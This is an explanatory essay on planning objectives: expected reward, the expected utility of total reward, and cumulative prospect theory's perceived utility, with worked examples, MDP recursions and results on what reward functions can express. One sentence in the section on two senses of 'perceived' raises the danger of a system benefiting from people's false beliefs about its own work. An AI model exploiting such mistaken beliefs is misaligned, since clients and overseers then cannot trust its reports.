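# Should planning systems maximise expected reward or a model of human perceived utility?

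## What a planner maximises and how people judge risky outcomes

Planning under uncertainty is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that choose actions whose results nobody can predict exactly. Such a program, called a planner, scores every plan and carries out the one with the highest score. When a planner acts for a person, by managing her money or driving her car, its designers have to decide what the score measures. It could measure the plan's average payoff or the person's own view of the plan, which can lead to different choices.

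Maximising expected reward can conflict with what people prefer, even in a simple choice between two sums of money. One option pays $100 for certain, and the other pays $130 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays 0.8 × $130 = $104 on average, $4 more than the certain option, yet people tend to take the $100. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair to explain why robots often mispredict the people around them. A planner choosing on somebody's behalf has a different problem, which is whether to take the option with the higher average or the one the person would probably choose.

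### Reward, utility and the total over a run

Planning problems are usually formalised as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the model assumes the future depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Because each next state can be random, one policy can lead to many different runs, each with a total reward equal to the sum of the rewards along it. The $100 choice is a very small MDP, with one decision, two actions, and a reward of 100, 130 or 0 before the process stops.

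Expected reward is the probability-weighted average of total reward over all the runs a policy can produce. Liu and Koenig (2012) observe in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* that most planners of this kind maximise it. In the example, maximising expected reward means choosing the gamble.

Expected utility leaves the probabilities alone and changes the payoffs. A utility function U turns a total reward into how much that total is worth to a particular person, and the planner maximises the average of U. With r_t for the reward at step t, the two objectives are:

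$$\text{expected reward}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\qquad \text{expected utility}=\mathbb{E}\Big[U\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)\Big]$$

A straight-line U gives the same choices as expected reward. A concave U, which flattens as the total grows, describes a cautious person, and a convex U describes someone who likes risk. If U is the square root, for example, the sure $100 is worth 10, the gamble is worth 0.8 × √130 ≈ 9.12, and the planner takes the $100.

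The utility function applies once, to the total payoff, which matters in longer problems. Someone with the same square-root utility who faces ten such choices in a row should prefer ten gambles to ten sure payments (an expected utility of 32.1 against 31.6), because good and bad luck partly cancel out. A planner that took the square root of each payoff separately would turn down all ten gambles.

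Perceived utility, the remaining candidate, is the value that a person sees in a risky prospect (a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities), according to some model of human perception. It transforms the probabilities as well as the payoffs. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) introduced the most commonly used model, cumulative prospect theory (CPT).

### A cautious choice breaks no axiom

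Kwon and colleagues call choosing the sure $100 suboptimal, and by the standard of expected reward it is, since it gives up $4 on average. The classical theory of rational choice has a looser standard. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person whose preferences meet a few axioms chooses as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function. She must rank all gambles consistently. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else. And if she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The axioms allow this function, U, to have any shape, not only a straight line, so a preference for the sure $100 is compatible with them.

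Liu and Koenig describe a choice between $4.5 million for certain and an even chance of $10 million or nothing. Many people take the certain money, although the gamble is worth $5 million on average. Under a suitably curved exponential utility function, the certain money has the higher expected utility, at −0.260 compared with −0.525 for the gamble. A planner that maximises expected reward would choose the gamble.

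Showing that someone violates the axioms of expected utility takes at least two choices. Suppose a person prefers a sure $100 to an 80% chance of $130. Now suppose she has only a one in four chance of getting the option she picks, so the choice is between a 25% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $130. Both chances of winning have fallen by the same factor, so under expected utility she must still prefer the $100 option, whatever her utility function. In experiments with pairs of this form, many people switch to the larger prize. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) named the underlying pattern the certainty effect, in which people overweight outcomes they consider certain relative to outcomes that are merely probable. No utility function can reproduce the switch, because it comes from how people treat the probabilities.

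### Cumulative prospect theory

CPT starts from a reference point, the level from which a person counts gains and losses. In the simplest case this is what she has now. A value function v then converts each gain or loss x into a subjective value:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

When the exponents are below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost relative to the reference point counts for less than the one before. If the two exponents are equal, a loss weighs λ times as much as a gain of the same size, so a coefficient λ above 1 represents loss aversion.

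Probabilities go through a weighting function, with one parameter for gains and another for losses:

$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},\qquad w^{-}(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions at a computer choosing between gambles and sure sums. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. The medians for γ and δ were 0.61 and 0.69. With γ at 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5%, an even chance as 42%, and a 95% chance as 79%.

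The theory is called "cumulative" because it applies the weighting functions w⁺ and w⁻ to cumulative probabilities. For a gain, the decision weight is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing strictly better. For a loss, it is w⁻ of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w⁻ of the chance of doing strictly worse. The value of a prospect is the sum of each outcome's v multiplied by its decision weight. The 1979 version of the theory transformed each probability separately, so it could rank one prospect above another that gave at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level. Economists call this a violation of stochastic dominance. Cumulative weights prevent it and also work for prospects with any number of outcomes.

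Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the weights with a die. A player rolls once, receives the number of dollars shown if it is even, and pays it if it is odd. Every face has a probability of about 0.167, but with the median parameters the $6 gain gets a weight of 0.24, while the $4 and $2 gains get 0.10 and 0.08. The model overweights the best and worst outcomes and underweights the middling ones. On average the game pays 50 cents, so an expected-reward planner would play. Its CPT value is about −1.4, so the modelled person declines. She declines because of loss aversion, and would accept if λ were below roughly 1.2.

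The $100 choice involves only gains, so λ does not apply. The value function gives v(130) ≈ 72.5 and v(100) ≈ 57.5. The weighting function gives w⁺(0.8) ≈ 0.607, so the gamble is worth 0.607 × 72.5 ≈ 44.0. The certain $100 has a weight of 1, so it is worth 57.5.

| What the planner maximises | Score of the sure $100 | Score of the gamble | Sure sum as good as the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
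| Expected reward | 100 | 104 | $104 | gamble |
| Expected utility, square root | 10 | 9.12 | $83 | $100 |
| Perceived utility, CPT with 1992 medians | 57.5 | 44.0 | $74 | $100 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The fourth column puts them on a common scale, and by that measure the CPT person is more cautious than the person with square-root utility. She would take the gamble only if her chance of winning rose to about 95%.

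Nearly all of this caution comes from the weighting function. A planner that used the 1992 value function with unweighted probabilities would choose the gamble, which scores 0.8 × 72.5 ≈ 58.0 and narrowly beats the $100. The weights also reproduce the switch in preference that expected utility rules out. With the one-in-four first stage, the 20% chance of $130 scores 18.9, higher than the 16.7 for the 25% chance of $100.

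When the payoffs become losses, the modelled person switches from avoiding risk to seeking it. She values a sure loss of $100 at −129.5 and an 80% chance of losing $130 at −109.1, so she takes the gamble, although it costs her $4 more on average. Tversky and Kahneman found a fourfold pattern of this kind in 22 of their 25 students, who avoided risk when gains were likely or losses unlikely, and sought it when gains were unlikely or losses likely.

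Moving the reference point can reverse the choice without changing any payoff. Suppose the person had already counted on $130. The sure $100 now feels like a $30 loss, worth −44.9, and the gamble feels like a 20% chance of losing $130, worth −41.9, so she prefers to gamble. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a similar example in its section *Prospect Theory*. Anthony owns $1 million and Betty owns $4 million. Each can choose to end up with $2 million for certain or take an even chance of ending up with $1 million or $4 million. If they share a utility curve over final wealth, utility theory predicts that they will make the same choice. Prospect theory predicts that Anthony, who stands to gain, will take the $2 million and that Betty, who stands to lose, will gamble. To compute perceived utility, a designer therefore needs to know what the person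 was expecting, and the MDP does not contain that information.

### How well the findings have held up

Most of these results have held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, unlike many well-known results in psychology. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the original 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, with the sums adjusted to local incomes. When they pooled the data across countries, 94% of the problems replicated, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts, the pairs of problems on which the theory rests. The contrast that failed was one test of the shift from caution over gains to risk-taking over losses, and it used two problems on which the new participants had no clear preference.

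Of the effects, 77% were smaller than in 1979. In the two problems closest to the $100 choice, people chose first between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. In the second problem, 65% of the 1979 participants chose the larger prize, compared with 51% of the new sample. People were still more willing to gamble once neither option was certain, as the theory predicts, but the results don't show a majority switching from the smaller prize to the larger one.

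Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in the new data and expected utility for about 44%. The gap slightly overstates prospect theory's advantage, because every choice that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. All the sums were hypothetical, as in 1979. The study tested the qualitative patterns, not the 1992 parameter values, so it does not particularly support the figure of 0.61.

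*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on loss aversion than data from 25 students. It combines 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and reports a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This is somewhat below the usual 2.25, which finance researchers have used in simulations for decades. In the earlier working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the median estimate was 1.69, a few large values pulled up the mean, and about 94% of the estimates exceeded 1.

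Two earlier meta-analyses discussed in the working paper found lower values: 1.49 for consumers' choices among brands, and 1.31 when the raw data of 17 articles were re-analysed with a single version of CPT. Studies that find little loss aversion may also be less likely to be published, and Brown and colleagues concede that no method corrects for this perfectly. The evidence that people are loss averse on average looks secure, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and a planner built on perceived utility would have to assume a particular value. The modelled person refuses the die game at any of these values, but if the stakes were less evenly balanced, she could play at 1.3 and refuse at 2.25.

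Individuals differ from the average, and their own answers vary from one session to the next. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. CPT's formula is also an approximation. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review a study in which people chose between gambles in more than 10,000 pairs. With that much data, a neural network free to fit any pattern predicted the choices better than every existing psychological theory, including CPT. A model that mixed several of the classic theories did equally well and needed much less data. CPT is still a compact summary of how people respond to risk, but more accurate models now exist.

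### Two senses of "perceived" and two jobs for a model

CPT assumes that people know the odds. Tversky and Kahneman's students saw each gamble's probabilities and expected value on the screen, and they still valued gambles as the weighting function describes. A student who gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.61 knows the chance is 80%. The weight describes how much that chance affects her valuation of the gamble.

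People can also be wrong about what happened. Suppose the planner takes the gamble and loses, but the client misreads her bank statement and believes she received $130 when she received nothing. A weighting function doesn't describe this error. Correcting it requires evidence about the world, whereas correcting a distorted view of known risks would require a judgment about how people ought to weigh them. The phrase "perceived utility" covers both cases. In most of the planning literature it refers to the distorted view of known risks, but the danger that a system might benefit from false beliefs about its own work concerns mistaken beliefs about outcomes.

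A planner can use a model of human perception as its objective or to predict what other people will do. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, use it as the objective. Their algorithms look for the policy whose total reward has the highest CPT value, which equals the expected total reward when the utility and weighting functions leave their inputs unchanged. Kwon and colleagues keep the robot's own reward as its objective and use CPT only to predict what the human beside it will do.

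Forecasting what people will do is a separate reason to use CPT. Robot designers often use a noisily rational model, in which a person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its expected reward, where the constant sets how noisy her choices are. For the $100 choice, this model always makes the gamble at least as likely as the sure money. More noise moves the prediction towards an even split but never past it, so the model cannot represent a population in which most people take the $100, whereas CPT can. Ho and Griffiths call such predictors forward models, and note that a designer can also run one backwards, as part of an inverse model that infers what people want from what they do.

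The designer of a planner has four options. The planner can maximise expected reward, which ignores attitudes to risk unless the rewards already reflect them. It can maximise the expected utility of total reward, which accounts for a person's caution but leaves the probabilities undistorted. It can maximise perceived utility, on the grounds that a system serving people should value risks the way they do. Or it can maximise expected reward or utility in its own decisions and use the model of perception only to predict people. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* takes this last position, applying utility theory to the agent's own decisions and considering how humans reason whenever the agent has to deal with them.

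## The case for maximising an expectation

### Averages over many repetitions

Suppose a planner can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses these amounts without giving the odds. If the odds are even, the gamble pays €75 on average. Over a hundred such choices, always taking the certain option earns €5,000, while always gambling earns about €7,500. Gambling earns less than €5,000 only if 33 or fewer of the gambles succeed, which has a probability of less than one in 2,000, so even a cautious client has good reason to prefer the higher average here.

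Koenig and Simmons (1993) give a general argument in *Utility-Based Planning*. An agent that can repeat a gamble many times, and cares only about its final wealth, can judge the gamble by its expected value, because the law of large numbers brings the average payoff close to that value as repetitions increase. Many planning problems fit this description. For example, a program that routes delivery vans makes thousands of small decisions, and a few minutes lost on one trip matter little if the average trip is shorter.

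### Planning one step at a time

Expected reward is also the easiest objective to plan for. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so a planner can split a long problem into single steps. Let V(s) be the highest expected reward that any policy can collect from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+d\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

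Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s'|s,a) is the probability that state s' comes next. The discount factor d makes later rewards count for less. It is below 1 in most problems without a fixed end, and 1 if delay doesn't matter. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives the standard result that, under mild technical conditions, the discounted equation has a unique solution and taking the maximising action in every state is an optimal policy.

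That policy depends only on the present state. The equation omits reward already collected because it adds the same constant to every option and so cannot change which is best. This saves a lot of computation. A problem with twenty steps and two possible outcomes per step has more than a million runs, but if those runs pass through the same few states, the planner can evaluate each state once per step and ignore how it got there. Koenig and Simmons note that without this shortcut the number of paths to examine can grow exponentially with the number of states.

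In the equation, the value of s' assumes that the planner will act optimally from s' onward, by the same criterion it used at the start. When the planner reaches s', it solves the same equation and gets the same answer, so it carries out its original plan. A planner that weights probabilities can abandon its own plan halfway.

Planners for large problems rarely find the best policy, so the objective must also rank suboptimal policies sensibly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) lists reliable comparison of such policies among the advantages of using expected utility theory to specify rewards. Expected reward shares this advantage because it is the case where utility is linear in reward.

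### Large stakes and a single try

The argument from repetition does not apply to a decision that someone faces only once. In *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, Koenig, Muise and Sanner give the example of contestants on the quiz show "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire", who typically pass up the option with the best expected payoff when deciding whether to go for the million-dollar question. They add that single, high-stakes decisions are common in areas where people would like to use AI planners, such as oil spills and spacecraft. The risk-averse client that Liu and Koenig describe, who would rather have $4.5 million than an even chance of $10 million, has no series of such choices to average over.

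The oldest example is the St. Petersburg paradox, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads, and a player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected reward, which is therefore infinite, so a player who maximised expected reward would pay everything she owned to play. According to Koenig and Simmons, most people offer about $10. Bernoulli's explanation was that people average the pleasure they get from money, not the money itself. Koenig and Simmons calculate that, with a logarithmic utility function, someone who owns $100 should pay at most $7.79, and someone who owns $1,000 at most $10.95.

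As an example of caution, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz claim that most people prefer 50 for certain to a 5% chance of 1,000, which has the same expected value, but they cite no experiment. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested tended to prefer the gamble when a gain was unlikely. CPT with the 1992 median parameters also gives the gamble a higher value, 57.4 against 31.3 for the certain 50. The evidence for caution is better when the chance of winning is moderate or high.

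Repetition can even make things worse if the stakes compound. Bäuerle and Rieder's *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* analyses a gambler who can bet any fraction of her capital on each of a series of games, winning or losing the amount she bets. If her chance of winning is above one half, maximising expected reward means betting everything every time. With a 60% chance of winning and ten games, this policy multiplies her capital by 6.2 on average. But a single loss leaves her with nothing, and she has a 99.4% chance of losing at least once. The law of large numbers does not make her result likely to be near the average, because the size of each bet depends on how the earlier ones turned out.

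A gambler with square-root utility bets much more moderately. Under Bäuerle and Rieder's formula, her optimal bet is about 38% of her capital on each game, however much she has and however many games remain. She still maximises an expectation, but it is the expected utility of her final capital.

The amended position keeps the expectation and applies the person's utility function to total reward. The task can determine that function, regardless of the person's temperament. Koenig and Simmons imagine a robot in a race where only first place counts and the rivals may be slightly faster, so its designers should want it to take chances. Koenig, Muise and Sanner mention a lunar rover that must reach its target before its energy runs out. Its utility function is a step, worth 1 if total consumption stays within the limit and 0 otherwise. In these cases, a planner that maximised average speed or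 minimised average energy use could pick the wrong plan.

### What the axioms prove

The main theoretical support for the amended position is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Its axioms concern preferences between risky prospects, which the theory calls lotteries. Write p ≽ q if a person likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, and p ≻ q if she strictly prefers it. In exact form, the four axioms are:

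- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.
- Independence: p ≻ q exactly when ap + (1 − a)r ≻ aq + (1 − a)r, for every lottery r and every probability a above 0 and below 1.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes independence as a cancellation law. The lottery r appears with the same probability on both sides, so the person can strike it out, as she would strike out a number that appears on both sides of an equation. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function U over outcomes such that

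$$p\succeq q\iff \mathbb{E}_p[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_q[U]$$

The preferences determine U except for its zero point and unit. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility of 4.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and that two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike express the same preferences.

In a sequential problem, the outcome is a whole run, including everything that happens along the way. The theorem assigns a utility to each run, but that utility need not depend only on total reward. Koenig and Simmons describe an agent that chooses each month among lotteries for that month's food. Food spoils within thirty days, so a month of plenty cannot make up for a month of hunger. A sum of monthly utilities describes this agent better than any utility function over the annual total. Both forms satisfy the axioms, so a designer has to find out which one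 fits. If the reward is money that the client can save, a utility function over the total is a good candidate.

The theorem also covers preferences at only one moment, so it does not establish that someone who prefers a plan today will still prefer it tomorrow, after carrying out part of it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a Bellman equation from axioms and needs a separate axiom, dynamic consistency, to ensure this. Even then, the two sets of axioms determine the equation only for policies that don't randomise later.

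*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines dynamic consistency for a person whose preferences depend on a summary of the past. If two plans begin with the same action, and she would prefer to continue with the first plan in every state that could follow, then she must prefer the first plan now. A planner with a fixed utility function for total reward meets this condition as long as it counts the reward it has already received. Otherwise, its later choices can conflict with its original plan.

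The theorem is also conditional on its axioms, so it does not show that people who violate them are making a mistake. It also does not account for the resources that planning uses. Koenig and Simmons state that maximising expected utility is rational for an agent that accepts the axioms and has unlimited planning resources.

### Why a planner cannot add up step utilities

Koenig and Simmons suspected that AI researchers had neglected attitudes to risk because handling them looked as easy as replacing every reward in the MDP with its utility and running the usual planner. They showed that this generally gives wrong plans, because the utility of a sum is not the sum of the utilities unless the utility function is a straight line through the origin. They also showed that the best action in a state can depend on how much the agent has gained or lost before reaching it.

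In their own example, an agent has utility −√c for a total cost of c. It can accept a further cost of 0.48 for certain or take an even chance of 0.10 or 1.00. If it has already incurred a cost of 0.10, the gamble has the higher expected utility (−0.75 compared with −0.76). If it has already incurred 1.00, the certain cost is better (−1.22 compared with −1.23). The agent's choice depends on its past costs, even though the options are the same.

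The €50 choice shows the same thing with larger differences. Lazzati and Metelli imagine a person who faces it with either nothing or €1,000 already earned. They expect most people to take the safe option in the first case, and say that the gamble makes more sense in the second. Square-root utility reproduces both choices. With nothing in hand, the safe option has a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √150 ≈ 6.12. With €1,000 in hand, the figures are √1,050 ≈ 32.40 for the safe option and 0.5 × √1,150 + 0.5 × √1,000 ≈ 32.77 for the gamble.

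| What the planner maximises | Nothing in hand: safe / risky | €1,000 in hand: safe / risky | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total reward | 50 / 75 | 1,050 / 1,075 | risky, risky |
| Expected utility of the total | 7.07 / 6.12 | 32.40 / 32.77 | safe, risky |
| Expected sum of step utilities | 7.07 / 6.12 | 38.69 / 37.75 | safe, safe |

In the last row, the planner adds √1,000 ≈ 31.62 to both options, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. It treats each payment as if the person had no other money, and chooses the safe option no matter how rich she is.

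With the even odds assumed here, a person with square-root utility should gamble once she has more than €6.25. Most people are probably more cautious than that. The square root keeps the arithmetic simple, but any utility function whose risk aversion falls with wealth can produce a similar switch from refusing a gamble to taking it, for some stakes and savings.

A policy that depends only on the present state has to make the same choice in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Lazzati and Metelli, whose main aim is to learn utility functions from observed behaviour, prove that the loss can be substantial by constructing a problem in which the best such policy falls 0.5 short of the optimum, where the reward for a single step is at most 1. They also prove that the utility function makes no difference when nothing in the environment is random, because every increasing function then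 favours the run with the highest total reward.

### Exponential utility

Some utility functions avoid the problem. Ronald Howard and James Matheson studied MDPs with exponential utility in 1972, in what Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call the first work on risk-sensitive MDPs. For a cautious person the function is U(w) = −e^(−kw), where a larger k means more caution. Suppose she has already collected y, and that the rest of the run will bring a random amount G. Then

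$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-k(y+G)}\big]=e^{-ky}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-kG}\big]$$

The factor e^(−ky) is positive and the same for every option, so it cannot affect the choice, and the planner can ignore the past. Without discounting, Bäuerle and Rieder's recursion for this case, adapted here to rewards, is almost as simple as the Bellman equation. If h_n(s) is the best score from state s with n steps left, then h_0(s) = −1 and

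$$h_n(s)=\max_a\; e^{-k\,r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h_{n-1}(s')$$

Rewards are multiplied instead of added. Koenig and Simmons used this structure to convert problems for risk-sensitive agents into ones that ordinary planners could solve.

Certainty equivalents make the results easier to read. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the person likes exactly as much. For a random payoff X and exponential utility it is

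$$C(X)=-\frac{1}{k}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-kX}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]-\frac{k}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

where the approximation, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz derive, holds for small k. The person starts from the expected reward and subtracts a charge for its variability. With k = 0.01 per euro, the exact formula values the €150 gamble at €49.17, just below the €50. If she already has €1,000, she compares €1,049.17 with €1,050 and again takes the safe option. Howard and Matheson called this the delta property: adding the same amount to every payoff adds that amount to the certainty equivalent. According to Koenig and Simmons, only linear and exponential utility functions have it.

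The delta property makes planning easy, but it makes exponential utility a poor description of most people. Koenig, Muise and Sanner note that risk-averse people typically become less risk-averse as they get richer. Someone with exponential utility and k = 0.01 would turn down the gamble even with a million euros in the bank. Exponential utility also cannot represent a deadline or an energy limit.

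It also undermines part of the argument from repetition. Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up, so the person with k = 0.01 values a hundred of the €150 gambles at €4,917 and prefers €5,000 for certain. The gambles would almost certainly earn her more, but her utility function gives enormous weight to the very rare runs in which most of them fail. The utility functions that Koenig and Simmons recommend are therefore counterexamples to their claim that an agent interested only in its final wealth can go by the expected value, whatever its attitude to risk, if it can repeat a gamble often enough. The hundred gambles are a good deal for most people, who are less afraid of improbable losses.

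The first of two remaining technical problems is discounting, which makes later rewards smaller and so reduces the amount at risk. A discount factor d turns the coefficient k into k·d after one step, k·d² after two, and so on, so the planner should gradually accept more risk. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, emphasise that the best policy may therefore change over time even when the environment does not. Their algorithms find policies that come as close to the optimum as the user wants. These policies change only during the first N steps, and N grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

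The other problem is that expected utility can be infinite. Liu and Koenig describe an agent that repeats an action until it succeeds, with an even chance of success each time. It can use a method with a reward of −1 per attempt or one with a reward of −2, and its utility for a total reward of w is −(1/2)^w. With the first method, needing t attempts has a probability of 1/2^t and a utility of −2^t, so every possible value of t contributes −1 to the expectation, and the sum is minus infinity. The second method also scores minus infinity, so the planner has no reason to prefer the first, although it loses half as much for any given number of attempts. Maximising expected reward would select the first method here, because the expected total rewards are −2 and −4.

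### Keeping a running total

The more general remedy is to include the accumulated reward in the state. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that this works for any continuous, increasing utility function. Each state becomes a pair (s, y), where y is the total so far. The planner gets no reward during the run and receives U(y) at the end. With n steps left, the best achievable expected utility satisfies

$$V_0(s,y)=U(y),\qquad V_n(s,y)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}\big(s',\,y+r(s,a)\big)$$

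This is a Bellman equation for an ordinary MDP. The €50 choice becomes two states, one with y = 0 and one with y = 1,000, and the policy can choose differently in each. The planner also once again sticks to its plans, because the state now includes everything that matters about the past. A planner that maximises expected utility is thus an expected-reward planner working on a larger problem, so the conflict between the two objectives is partly about what the state should record.

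The drawback is the size of that problem. If every reward is a small whole number of euros, the number of possible totals grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If the rewards are irregular amounts, almost every sequence can produce a different total, and Lazzati and Metelli warn that the number of states can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. Discounting adds another component to the state, because the planner must also track the weight of the next reward.

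Designers can reduce the computation in several ways. They can round the totals to a grid, although Zhang and colleagues say that existing methods of this kind often lack explicit error bounds. Koenig, Muise and Sanner review planners that store, for each original state, a curve of how the value of being there depends on wealth. Approximating the curve from above and below with a few straight segments gives an estimate of the error and lets the designer trade accuracy for speed. A planner can also look only a few steps ahead, maximise expected utility over those steps, take the first action and repeat. Koenig and Simmons point out that this limits the work per decision but may miss later consequences.

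Some problems need no extra variable to track the running total. In Bäuerle and Rieder's gambling problem, for example, the gambler's capital is already the state. Much the same would be true of an application that manages a client's savings.

### What a reward function can express

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask which preferences a reward function can represent without any change to the state. The answer depends on what "represent" means, and they consider two definitions. The first requires only that one desired policy come out best, and under it a reward function can represent any policy that picks a definite action in each state. They prefer the second, which requires the reward function to rank all policies correctly, because real planners usually end up with a policy that is not the best.

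Skalse and Abate prove that no reward function on the original states can reproduce the ranking given by a curved utility function of total reward. The result covers exponential and quadratic utility functions, as well as isoelastic ones such as the square root. It does not contradict Koenig and Simmons's conversion for exponential utility, because that conversion changes more than the rewards. Koenig, Muise and Sanner show that the exponential factors in effect become discount rates that vary from step to step.

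A planner with several goals faces a similar restriction. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward function can combine separate rewards only as a weighted sum. If a designer wants to judge policies by the worse of their average scores for speed and safety, a weighted sum cannot express this except in trivial cases, such as when one score is always lower. They also consider instructions about what the agent must be able to do, such as "always be able to return to the start". An ordinary reward function typically cannot represent these, because a policy can satisfy them without the agent ever going back.

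Abel and Ho review a related 2021 result, by Abel and other co-authors, about dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function cannot express some of these divisions. For example, a robot passes two junctions, one after the other, and reaches the second whichever way it turns at the first. Its owner will accept any policy that turns the same way at both. A reward function gives each turn a number and adds the numbers, so the total for left-left plus the total for right-right must equal the total for left-right plus the total for right-left. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than the other two. As with the €50 choice, the robot would need to remember what it had done.

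Abel and Ho also describe a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues, which states that preferences correspond to an ordinary reward function if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called temporal indifference. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to problems with a fixed discount factor. Without discounting, the axiom means that what comes first must not affect how a person compares what comes next. For any two prospects A and B and any first step t, she must be indifferent between two gambles, one with an even chance of "t and then A" or "B alone", and the other with an even chance of "t and then B" or "A alone".

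The person with square-root utility breaks this rule while obeying the other four. Let t be a payment of €1,000, A the certain €50 and B the €150 gamble. If a coin flip decides whether she gets t and then A, or only B, her expected utility is (32.40 + 6.12)/2 ≈ 19.26. If it decides whether she gets t and then B, or only A, her expected utility is (32.77 + 7.07)/2 ≈ 19.92. She prefers the second coin flip because it gives her the gamble when she is rich and the certain money when she is poor. This is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard. Getting from their theorem to the claim that an agent should maximise a sum of rewards requires the fifth axiom, which a cautious person has no obvious reason to accept.

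These limits apply to a fixed description of the state, and adding a running total to the state removes many of them. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* adds such a total, which it calls a stock. According to Abel and Ho, this approach can handle goals such as keeping a total within a given range. But a larger state cannot reproduce the certainty effect, because any reward function, even one that depends on the entire past, ranks policies by an expectation over runs, and every such ranking satisfies independence.

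## The case for planning on perceived utility

Some researchers stop maximising an expectation because no reward function can reproduce the certainty effect. Prashanth and colleagues want systems that people have to live with, such as traffic lights, to produce the long-term outcomes that best match those people's preferences. They argue that the psychological evidence rules out expected utility as a description of these preferences, whatever the shape of the utility function, and that cumulative prospect theory (CPT) describes them better. On this argument, a system meant to satisfy its users should maximise CPT value.

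### Lights that commuters would approve of

Suppose a new timing plan for traffic lights shortens a commuter's trip by 5 minutes on 70% of days and lengthens it by 6 minutes on the other 30%. Her average trip becomes 1.7 minutes shorter, so a planner that maximises expected reward adopts the plan. A planner that maximises CPT value, with her usual trip as the reference point and the 1992 median parameters, rejects it. This planner scores the good days at 2.2 and the bad days at −3.6, mostly because of loss aversion, and would adopt the plan only if the loss-aversion parameter λ were below about 1.4. On this view the second planner is right, because the commuter has to live with the change and would resent it.

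The example depends on treating each day as a separate prospect. Over 250 working days she would almost certainly come out ahead, by about seven hours, and the CPT value of the yearly total is strongly positive. CPT does not specify the period over which people add up their gains and losses, so the designer has to choose one.

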